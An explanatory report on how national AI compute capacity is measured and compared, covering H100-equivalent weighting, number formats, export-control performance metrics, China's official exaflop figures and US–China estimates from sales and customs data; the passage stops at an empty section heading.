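# Quality-Adjusted Measures of National AI Compute Capacity

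## What does it mean to count a country's AI compute?

A country's AI compute is the computing power it can use to train AI models, run them for users, and test ideas for better ones. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, including the H100. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend line. Since nobody can develop or run advanced AI without these chips, researchers and governments want to know how many each country has.

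Counting a country's AI chips gives a misleading measure of its computing power. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power had gone since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of it in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Reporting on the estimate for a Taiwanese news service, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gave China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Both figures can be right if the average chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips and to US export controls, which restrict the sale of the fastest chips to China.

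One quarter's deliveries show how a chip count can differ from a quality-adjusted count. For early 2024, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists about 139,000 of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with the export controls, and about 112,500 Huawei Ascends, or roughly 250,000 chips in total. Epoch AI converts these to about 66,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), which count each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100's. The Huawei quantities are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

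A count also depends heavily on which chips qualify as AI chips. Epoch AI includes hardware that developers have used to train notable models, as well as hardware whose description, number formats or product family indicate that it was made for machine learning. These criteria admit some very weak chips. It takes about fourteen of Google's TPU v4i to match one H100, but each counts the same as an H100. Misclassifying such chips has little effect on a total of computing power.

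### What an accelerator does

For computing purposes, an AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To run the model, a chip multiplies the input by these parameters and adds up the results, billions of times. An ordinary processor performs a modest number of these steps at once, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time.

An operation is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers, and a chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it can perform in theory. The H100's peak speed is about 2,000 trillion operations per second. A model with 70 billion parameters is mid-sized by current standards. To produce one token (a word or part of one), the chip uses each of the model's parameters about once, with one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 140 billion operations. At peak speed, an H100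 would produce about 14,000 tokens a second.

The H100's speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second applies only to 8-bit numbers. A number format fixes how many bits represent each number. With fewer bits, the arithmetic units can be smaller and simpler and each number takes less time to move, but the chip rounds more coarsely. The H100 performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and well under 100 trillion on the 64-bit numbers that weather and physics simulations often need. So a speed means little unless its format is given. Epoch AI converts chips by their 8-bit speed, while Federal Reserve (2026) staff chart AI clusters in 16-bit operations per second. Comparing their raw figures directly would introduce an error of about a factor of two, even if the sources otherwise agreed. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the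 16-bit speed.

The first caveat in *Transformative AI and Compute* is that datasheet speeds are peak figures. A chip's arithmetic units reach them only if data arrive fast enough, and often they don't. A model's parameters sit in memory beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read them. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read for every token. A single user can therefore get at most 48 tokens a second, though the arithmetic units could handle 14,000. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once, so that each pass through the parameters produces a token for every user.

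Links between chips matter for a similar reason. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread them over many chips. These chips must exchange partial results at every step, and slow links leave the processors idle for part of each step.

The process node, the generation of manufacturing technology such as 7 nm or 3 nm, differs from all of these because a chip's peak speed already reflects it. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC turns into the leading accelerators. Two chips with identical speed, memory and links can do the same work whichever node they come from, so marking one down for its older node would count the same weakness twice. The node does affect how much power the chips draw and how many of them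 a country's factories can make.

### How many reference chips would do the same job?

A quality-adjusted count measures a country's compute as the number of chips of one reference type that would do the same job, rather than as the total number of chips. Each chip's quality weight is the number of reference chips it counts as. If the H100 is the reference and chips are compared by peak 8-bit speed, the H20 has a weight of about 0.15, so a country needs almost seven H20s to match one H100.

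Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "the same job." Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The two chips have the same peak speed, so Epoch AI counts one H200 as one H100. SemiAnalysis lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second for the H100, and 141 gigabytes and 4.8 trillion bytes a second for the H200. The table shows how these differences affect the 70-gigabyte model above.

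| Job | H100 | H200 | H200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 1.0 |
| Text for one user (tokens per second, at most) | 48 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Memory left for users' conversations (gigabytes) | 10 | 71 | 7.1 |

So an H200 counts as one H100, or one and a half, or seven. The figure of seven arises because the chip has to keep a record of each user's conversation in memory, and an H100 has little room for these records after loading this model. But two H100s with a fast link between them could share one copy of the model and have 90 gigabytes left over, more than a single H200. If the job allows linked chips, the weight falls from seven to below two. Better data would not make these numbers agree, because they measure different things. Anyone who publishes a national total in H100e has chosen one of these measures, usually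 the one in the first row of the table.

The choice of measure also affects aggregate figures. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses an index that compares chips for serving models by memory and the links between chips as well as by speed. Li applied that index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power, calculated for the same chips, had grown 2.6-fold.

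### Capacity in existence and capacity added

A country's AI compute can be counted as a stock, the capacity that exists at a date, or as a flow, the capacity added during a period. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2026) puts the world stock at 17.1 million H100e and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the flow, measured as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock's growth rate is higher because its average includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth must move toward that rate.

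When sales grow 2.5 times a year, the last twelve months account for about 60% of all the compute ever delivered. A country that held a tenth of the world's compute and then bought nothing for a year would end it with about 4%, even if it lost no chips. A country's share of the stock can therefore differ substantially from its share of new deliveries. The United States took 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, but a reported 78% in the first half of 2026.

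Chip shipments mix quantity and quality, just as stocks do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. Most of that doubling came from the larger number of chips, and the rest came from a gain of about 21% in the average chip's power, because Google had moved to more powerful models.

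Adding up past flows gives only an approximate stock, because some old chips have failed or gone out of service and some new ones are not yet running. Epoch AI dates most chips from when the vendor books the revenue, which can be when a server assembler takes delivery. The assembler still has to build and ship the server, and installation can take weeks or months more. The flow is growing so fast that a one-quarter delay affects a sizable share of the total.

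### Whose compute is it?

Suppose a Chinese internet company rents 10,000 accelerators in a Malaysian data center, and an American cloud company owns them. Three measures would each count these chips once but assign them to different countries. A territorial measure counts compute by where it is located, so it credits Malaysia. An ownership measure credits the United States, the country of the firm that owns the chips. A use measure credits China, whose firm runs its models on them.

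Published estimates differ on whether to count compute that a country's firms rent abroad. Epoch AI assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, and notes that Chinese firms can rent capacity offshore. Its estimate of chip smuggling covers only hardware that physically entered China, and leaves out cloud compute abroad, which US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes compute that Chinese firms use remotely through the cloud, and estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world's compute. That is a little above the customs-based estimate of 10%, but the two estimates also differ in date and method, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of renting alone.

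The compute on a country's territory is hard to establish because chips move and the records do not always show it. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on the Malaysian figures would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia. Chips in transit raise a different problem. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, relays a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Counting each H200 as one H100e, that is nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China through 2025, 660,000 H100e, which would be about a third of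 the country's total. Whether the Hong Kong chips belong in a figure for "China" depends on the definition used, which most headlines omit.

Control is a poor basis for choosing a measure because it can be divided. Malaysia's government could cut the power to the rented cluster, the American owner could end the contract, and the US government could forbid the arrangement. Until one of them acts, the Chinese firm can use the machines. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find a similar split across the wider industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, and its own firms hold one position. Liu and Turobov argue that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activities establishes government control by itself.

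### What forecasters want the number for

One use of a national count is to estimate the largest training run that a country could carry out. Training a frontier model requires many chips that constantly exchange results, so the size of the run is limited by the biggest cluster (or group of well-connected clusters) that one developer can use. A national total is a poor guide to that limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Cluster data also have gaps, and Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

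Forecasts of how widely a country can deploy AI require a measure of its capacity to serve models. Scattered data centers are less of a handicap for this purpose, since chips serving separate users do not need to communicate, and older chips can still be useful. Memory matters more, so the lower rows of the H200 table are better guides than the first. Location matters for services whose users need quick answers or whose data must legally stay in the country, and much less for others.

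Capacity for AI research is the hardest of these to infer from national figures. Researchers run many experiments of different sizes and are limited by the compute their own laboratory can spare, so this capacity needs to be measured by each organization's compute use. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it out or use it for things like ranking advertisements. OpenAI mostly rents its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's total at that date. For Google and Meta, the estimate relies on a first-pass guess that each company's AI laboratory gets about half of its parent's chips.

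A forecast of a country's compute for next year also needs the flow of new chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits the AI buildout because new factories take years to build. If so, a country's chip orders and manufacturing capacity are a better guide to its position in a year than the chips it already has.

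## How are unlike chips added up into one total?

H100e weights unlike chips by peak 8-bit speed, but others use different measures. American export officials combine speed with bit length, and since January 2026 they have also looked at memory. Governments that announce national capacity usually quote exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), often without giving the number format.

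### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the formula for a fleet's H100e, which is a sum over the types of chip:

H100e = n₁ × (s₁ ÷ 1,979) + n₂ × (s₂ ÷ 1,979) + …

Here n is the number of chips of one type, s is that type's peak 8-bit speed in trillions of operations per second, and 1,979 is the H100's speed in the same units. One million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

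The speeds must be "dense" ones. Nvidia's datasheets also list "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The H100's sparse speed is 3,958, exactly twice its dense speed, but developers rarely arrange their models so that a chip can reach it. Dividing one chip's sparse speed by another's dense speed mistakenly doubles the weight.

Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because AI companies now use them widely to run models, and the major laboratories also use them in training. It says another bit length could give different ratios between chips, but that the choice seldom matters because a chip's peak speed usually halves when the numbers get twice as long. The H100, A100, H20 and B200 all follow this pattern from 8 bits to 16, but it holds less well outside that range. The H100 has no special circuits for 4-bit numbers and handles them no faster than 8-bit ones,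 while the B200 handles them twice as fast. One B200 therefore equals about five H100s in 4-bit operations, but about two and a half in 8-bit operations. The H100 slows down about fifteenfold from 16 bits to 32, which matters a great deal for China's official figures.

The choice of reference chip does not affect any country's share of the total. Epoch AI picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because people can picture a number of chips more easily than a number of operations. Using the B200 instead would divide every weight and every national total by 2.5.

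| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Weight (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560 to 800 | 0.34 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 | 0.77 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Google TPU v7 | about 4,600 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 5,000 | 2.5 |

Huawei's weights are the least certain. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimate in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that Huawei shipped about 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C in 2025, equal to 70,000 and 460,000 H100e, or 0.35 and 0.77 per chip. The 910B comes in several versions with 16-bit speeds between 280 and 400 trillion operations per second, and the table's 0.34 is based on the middle of that range. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about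 twice the 16-bit speed. They count about 600,000 of the 910B shipped over two years, which would total 170,000 H100e if all were the slowest version and 243,000 if all were the fastest.

The 910B's weight is based on its 8-bit speed for integers (INT8), whereas the H100's 1,979 also applies to 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). Floating-point numbers cover a much wider range of sizes, which makes them easier to train with. Epoch AI accepts either format, so its formula gives the 910B full credit for arithmetic that suits running a model better than training one.

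Suppose a country owns 230,000 accelerators of five types:

| Chip | Number | Weight | H100e | Share of chips | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 100,000 | 0.15 | 15,000 | 43% | 16% |
| Ascend 910B | 50,000 | 0.34 | 17,000 | 22% | 18% |
| A100 | 40,000 | 0.32 | 12,800 | 17% | 14% |
| Ascend 910C | 30,000 | 0.77 | 23,100 | 13% | 25% |
| B200 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 4% | 27% |
| Total | 230,000 | | 92,900 | | |

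The average chip in this fleet is worth 0.40 of an H100. The 10,000 B200s contribute more to the total than the 100,000 H20s, so a 10% error in the B200 count would change the total more than a 15% error in the H20 count. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the count of the fastest chips first.

Adding chips up this way treats them as perfect substitutes, so that about seven H20s always equal one H100. It also treats each chip's peak speed as a fair guide to the work it does. H100e is a special case of the hedonic functions statisticians use to value a product's characteristics, with all the weight on a single characteristic.

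### How export controls weight processors

Governments faced the same problem long before AI chips existed. The United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers, and officials needed one number to rank machines with different processors. From the early 1990s until 2006 they used composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. The calculation started from the rate R at which a processor performed operations and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits the processor handled at a time:

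theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit processor got a factor of 1, a 32-bit processor two thirds and a 16-bit processor one half. If a computer had several processors, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75% or less. The discount was larger when the links between processors were slow or the group was large. H100e has no such discount, so the ten-thousandth chip in a cluster adds as much to the total as the first.

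In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the roughly 40 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, had agreed on a few months earlier. APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, and it sorts processors into two classes:

APP = 0.9 × (peak speed of the vector processors) + 0.3 × (peak speed of all other processors)

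A vector processor has instructions that work on long rows of numbers at once, and the regulation specifies how many registers it must have and how long they must be. Ordinary server processors don't meet that definition. If two computers each have a peak speed of 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the one with vector processors has an APP of 9 weighted teraflops and the one with ordinary processors has an APP of 3. The factors allow for the fact that vector machines sustained more of their peak speed on scientific problems. Officials applied this allowance to a whole class of processor without testing individual machines, which made it easy to administer but crude. They also had to raise the licensing threshold as technology improved, from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 since then.

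APP says little about AI chips, since they do nearly all their work on numbers shorter than 64 bits. The H100 performs only about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, less than 2% of its 8-bit speed. So when the US government set out in October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China, it multiplied speed by bit length instead. In its present form, this measure is total processing performance (TPP):

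TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the TPP formula multiplies by 2. The H100 performs about 990 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The regulation uses dense speeds, as Epoch AI does. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 therefore gives the same weight as the H100e formula for any chip whose speed halves as the bits double. In the 4-bit case, the B200 still counts as about two and a half H100s under TPP, because doubling the operations and halving their length cancel out.

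The October 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and could therefore be legally exported to China. In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on links and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only area made with modern, non-planar transistors. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips that were each below 4,800. A chip now falls under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

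| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The limits are just low enough to cover the A100, which was the leading AI chip until the H100 replaced it. A second, milder tier of controls begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just short of both sets of limits, evidently because Nvidia designed it to.

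Of these two measures, only TPP can be added up. A fleet's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP, and dividing that sum by 15,832 gives the total in H100e. Adding densities would be meaningless, because a chip twice as large with the same density has twice the TPP.

In the H20, Nvidia cut the arithmetic and kept fast memory, which TPP ignores. In April 2025 the government closed that gap for China by requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or its links. Nine months later memory entered the text of the regulation itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register on January 15, relaxed the rules for some chips that go to buyers in China and Macau. The Bureau had presumed that it would refuse such exports. It now decides case by case if a chip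 meets two conditions:

- Its TPP is below 21,000.
- Its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This is the memory bandwidth summed over all the memory directly attached to the chip, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package.

Nvidia's H200 passes easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau also names, only just passes, with about 20,900 and 6,000. A B200 fails on both counts. American trade policy uses the same two characteristics. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% tariff from the same month on chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth within a set range. The H100 and H200 have identical TPP, so an H100e total counts them as the same, but the tariff covers the H200 and not the H100, whose memory is too slow to fall within the range.

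Still, the law contains no quality weight that combines speed and memory. It sets a separate threshold for each and doesn't specify how much extra speed would make up for slower memory. A chip with a TPP of 20,000 and a bandwidth of 6,000 passes the test, while a chip with a TPP of 10,000 and a bandwidth of 7,000 fails, but this doesn't establish which chip is better. Applicants must also declare the speed of the chip's links, the capacity of the memory in its package and its peak power consumption, none of which the Bureau uses for this test.

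The same rule limits exports to China and Macau separately for each product, rather than capping their total compute. The aggregate TPP that goes to China or Macau may not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP that has gone to American customers. Because the comparison is for "the same advanced computing commodities", the chip's TPP cancels. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s to American customers, up to 500,000 may go to China, whatever the H200's TPP. The Bureau therefore never has to add an H200 to an MI325X, whereas anyone estimating China's total does.

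### China's official exaflops

China publishes national totals of "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), meaning computing power for AI. The best-known figure, 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, comes from the National Data Administration's report on the country's digital development, published on June 8, 2026. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the figure as 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop) and labels it FP16, a number format. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026), an English-language report from China's trade promotion council, gives the same figure without the format.

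Without the label, a reader who wants to know how many H100s this is could get almost any answer:

| Format assumed | H100 peak speed (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 1,590 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| FP16 | 989 | 1.6 million |
| FP32 | 67 | 24 million |
| FP64 | 34 | 47 million |

The FP32 row is so far from the one above it because the H100 does 8-bit and 16-bit work in circuits built for multiplying matrices, but does ordinary 32-bit work in general-purpose circuits, of which it has far fewer. Nvidia also advertises a format called TF32, which takes 32-bit inputs but keeps only 19 bits of each. The H100 runs TF32 in the matrix circuits at about 494 trillion operations per second. Mistaking this speed for the FP32 speed would give a total of 3.2 million H100s.

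FP32 could be ruled out even without the label, because it would imply 24 million H100s in China alone, more than Stanford's estimate of 17.1 million H100e for the whole world. Read as FP16, the figure converts to 1.6 million H100e, because most accelerators, like the H100, run half as fast in 16 bits as in 8. The conversion is good enough for a total, but it cannot correct for chips that the Chinese authorities count and Epoch AI does not.

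China's own statisticians used FP32 until recently. The previous year's edition of the same report, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), put the country's total computing power at 280 exaflops, labelled FP32. A summary of the national data survey on the Changzhi government's website adds that 90 of those were for AI. According to Xinhua (2026), capacity stood at 2,185 exaflops in FP16 at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, or a little under threefold growth. Comparing the 90 with the 1,590 mixes formats and gives a much higher figure, almost eighteenfold growth in a single year.

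The same mistake is easy to make when checking China's progress against its old targets. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, set a goal of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. The AI share is 105 exaflops, so 1,590 looks like fifteen times the target. The plan doesn't state a number format, but its glossary equates one exaflop with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Tianhe-2A has a peak speed of about 100 petaflops in FP64 and twice that in FP32, so five of them make half an exaflop in FP64 and a whole one in FP32. The target was therefore almost certainly in FP32, like the 280 exaflops reported for 2024.

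A total in FP32 can be converted to FP16 only by someone who knows which chips are in it. For 2024, the market research company IDC estimated China's AI computing power at 725.3 exaflops, as the journalist 谷 reported, while the official figure was 90. IDC counts in FP16 and the official figure is in FP32, so IDC's figure should be nearly fifteen times the official one if the chips were all H100s. It is only eight times as large. Dividing each figure by the H100's speed at the matching precision gives 730,000 H100s for IDC and 1.3 million for the official figure. Part of the explanation is that chips differ in how much they slow down at 32 bits.

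Totals also depend on which machines are counted. The CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), a yearbook of computing power from a think tank under China's industry ministry, gives two national totals for 2023: 230 exaflops installed in data centers, and 435 exaflops across all the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years. The larger figure includes 21.9 million general-purpose servers and 1.14 million AI servers, wherever they ended up and whether or not they were still running. It is nearly twice the smaller one, even without any disagreement about how fast each chip is.

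The format also affects the often-quoted share of China's computing power that is for AI. In 2024 that share was 32%, or 90 exaflops out of 280. Replacing the 90 with IDC's 725 and keeping the other 190 raises the share to 79%, even though the installed chips are the same. Xinhua's later report that AI will make up more than 90% of the total by 2030 can be compared with the 32% only if both use the same formats.

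Official sources do not always agree, even when they use the same number format. Xinhua's figure for the end of June 2026 is 2,185 exaflops, while Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, as giving 2.4 million petaflops, or 2,400 exaflops. Hu put the increase since the end of 2025 at 50.9%, which implies an end-2025 total of 1,590 exaflops. That matches the FP16 series, so he was also using FP16. The two figures differ by 215 exaflops, equivalent to about 217,000 H100s.

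Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives a newer figure of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% from a year earlier. That implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. Capacity would then have grown by half in the last three months of 2025, but it grew by only 19% between June and September 2026. China may have installed that many chips in one quarter, but it seems at least as likely that the statisticians changed which facilities they counted. A forecaster who fits a trend through these points should allow for that possibility.

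China's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets a target of 9,800 exaflops for 2030. Neither the plan nor the Henan government's English summary, *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026), gives a number format. But the plan's table lists 1,590 exaflops for 2025, the same as the FP16 total, so the target is also in FP16. That equals 9.9 million H100s, or about 3.9 million B200s.

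Reaching the target from 1,590 exaflops takes growth of 44% a year for five years. China already had 2,592 exaflops by September 2026, so it now needs about 37% a year, a quarter of the rate it reported for the past year. Liu Wenqiang, a vice president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, expects capacity to approach 10,000 exaflops in 2030, close to the target, with 85% of it for running models. With that share, FP16 may be a poor unit by then, because chips for running models increasingly gain their speed from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and a total in FP16 misses most of that gain.

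### Linpack, AI exaflops and GPU counts

The Top500 has ranked the world's supercomputers by measured speed since 1993. Each machine's owner runs Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64, and submits the result. El Capitan, an American machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 1.74 exaflops when it took first place in November 2024. According to You and colleagues, it has about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips. Each can perform about 1,960 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the machine's peak 8-bit speed is about 87 exaflops, about 50 times its speed in the ranking.

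Linpack also changes how chips compare. The MI300A is meant more for scientific computing than for AI, and its peak FP64 speed is about 61 trillion operations per second, against 34 for the H100. One MI300A therefore equals 1.8 H100s by FP64 speed, but one H100 by 8-bit speed. A country that has invested in scientific machines will look stronger on the Top500 than in H100e. The Top500 is also a poor source for national AI totals because submission is voluntary and companies rarely run Linpack on their AI clusters.

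Britain announces its public research capacity in "AI exaflops". Its largest public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each with the same or nearly the same 8-bit speed as an H100. The government credits it with 21 AI exaflops, which matches only the chips' sparse speed. At 3,958 trillion sparse operations per second, 5,448 chips give 21.6 exaflops, and at the dense speed they give 10.8. On Linpack the machine reached 0.22 exaflops. In July 2025 the government promised to expand the network that includes Isambard-AI to 420 AI exaflops by 2030. If that figure also uses sparse speeds, it equals about 106,000 H100e, or 1% of China's target. Comparing the 420 exaflops directly with China's 9,800 would give 4%. Britain's target also covers only public research computing, whereas China's covers the whole country.

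The British government measures national AI capacity in electricity. It expects to need at least 6 gigawatts of data centers suitable for AI by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone, so 6 gigawatts would run about 4.3 million H100s at 700 watts each. The same electricity would run about 2.5 million B200s at 1,200 watts each, equivalent to 6.3 million H100s. The same number of gigawatts therefore supports more computing power with each generation of chips.

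The European Union mixes units. JUPITER, its fastest supercomputer, reached one exaflop in FP64 on Linpack, but the European Commission describes its planned "AI gigafactories" by chip count, at about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Each site would have 100,000 H100e if its operators bought H100s, or 250,000 if they bought B200s. India counts chips too. The mission its cabinet approved in March 2024 called for at least 10,000 GPUs for shared use, and suppliers have since offered a mix of Nvidia, AMD and Intel models. To compare India's total with China's, a forecaster would need the number of each model and would then have to apply the H100e formula.

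## How much AI compute do the United States and China have, and why do estimates differ?

Most published estimates give the United States between five and nine times as much AI compute as China. The main counts put about 1.6 to 1.9 million H100e on Chinese territory at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million worldwide. Chinese firms may have rented another million abroad. Nobody has a register of chips to check these numbers against, so analysts work from sales revenue, customs forms, lists of data centers, satellite images or the amount of work that Chinese AI firms do. Each kind of evidence misses something different.

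### Revenue divided by price

Chipmakers seldom publish how many chips they sell, but listed companies must report their revenue, so Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate chip sales. For Nvidia, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI computing products, subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip models based on executives' comments about the sales mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. These prices are uncertain because Nvidia publishes no price list and large buyers negotiate. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, so every $10 billion of revenue implies sales of 313,000 to 400,000 chips.

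In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that can be used to test the model. Through October, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips (mainly the B200 and B300), excluding China. The last row of the table counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s.

| | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
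|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips (millions) | 4.0 | 4.3 | +8% |
| Blackwell chips (millions) | 3.0 | 2.54 | −15% |
| All chips (millions) | 7.0 | 6.84 | −2% |
| All chips (millions of H100e) | 11.5 | 10.65 | −7% |

The two errors almost cancel in the number of chips, but less so in H100e, because each missing Blackwell counts for more than each surplus Hopper. Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells because he counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Treating his figure as 6 million packages would wrongly add 7.5 million H100e to the world total.

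An error of 7% is small, but the test covers only chips sold outside China. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates of chip shipments instead of working from revenue.

Sales data give a world total, which must then be divided among countries. Epoch AI assigns Nvidia's chips to owners using financial filings, company statements and analysts' estimates. On that basis, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese firms at just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added on April 30, 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, about as much compute as the first version credited to all Chinese firms.

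### Customs records

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate tracks chips rather than spending. According to 何, it relies on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so a chip bound for another country has to cross a border and leave a record. Chips that China makes itself may not cross a border, so Epoch AI adds those from production data. This gives the 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

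Customs forms give only values and broad product categories, so analysts have to work out which chips were shipped. Juniewicz's mismatch in the Malaysian trade figures, for example, is about $3 billion of servers. If these were H100 servers, which cost around $35,000 per chip, they would provide about 86,000 H100e. If they were Blackwell servers, which cost around $45,000 per chip, they would contain about 67,000 chips and provide 167,000 H100e, about twice as much compute for the same declared value.

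The customs series also shows the American share rising, to 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. If sales grew 2.5-fold each year throughout, that half-year accounts for about 37% of everything delivered since 2022, and the American share up to the end of 2025 must have been about 69%. 何 also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 75% for the same date. That estimate may include data centers that American companies own abroad, which could explain the gap, though the two estimates also use different data.

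### Lists of known clusters

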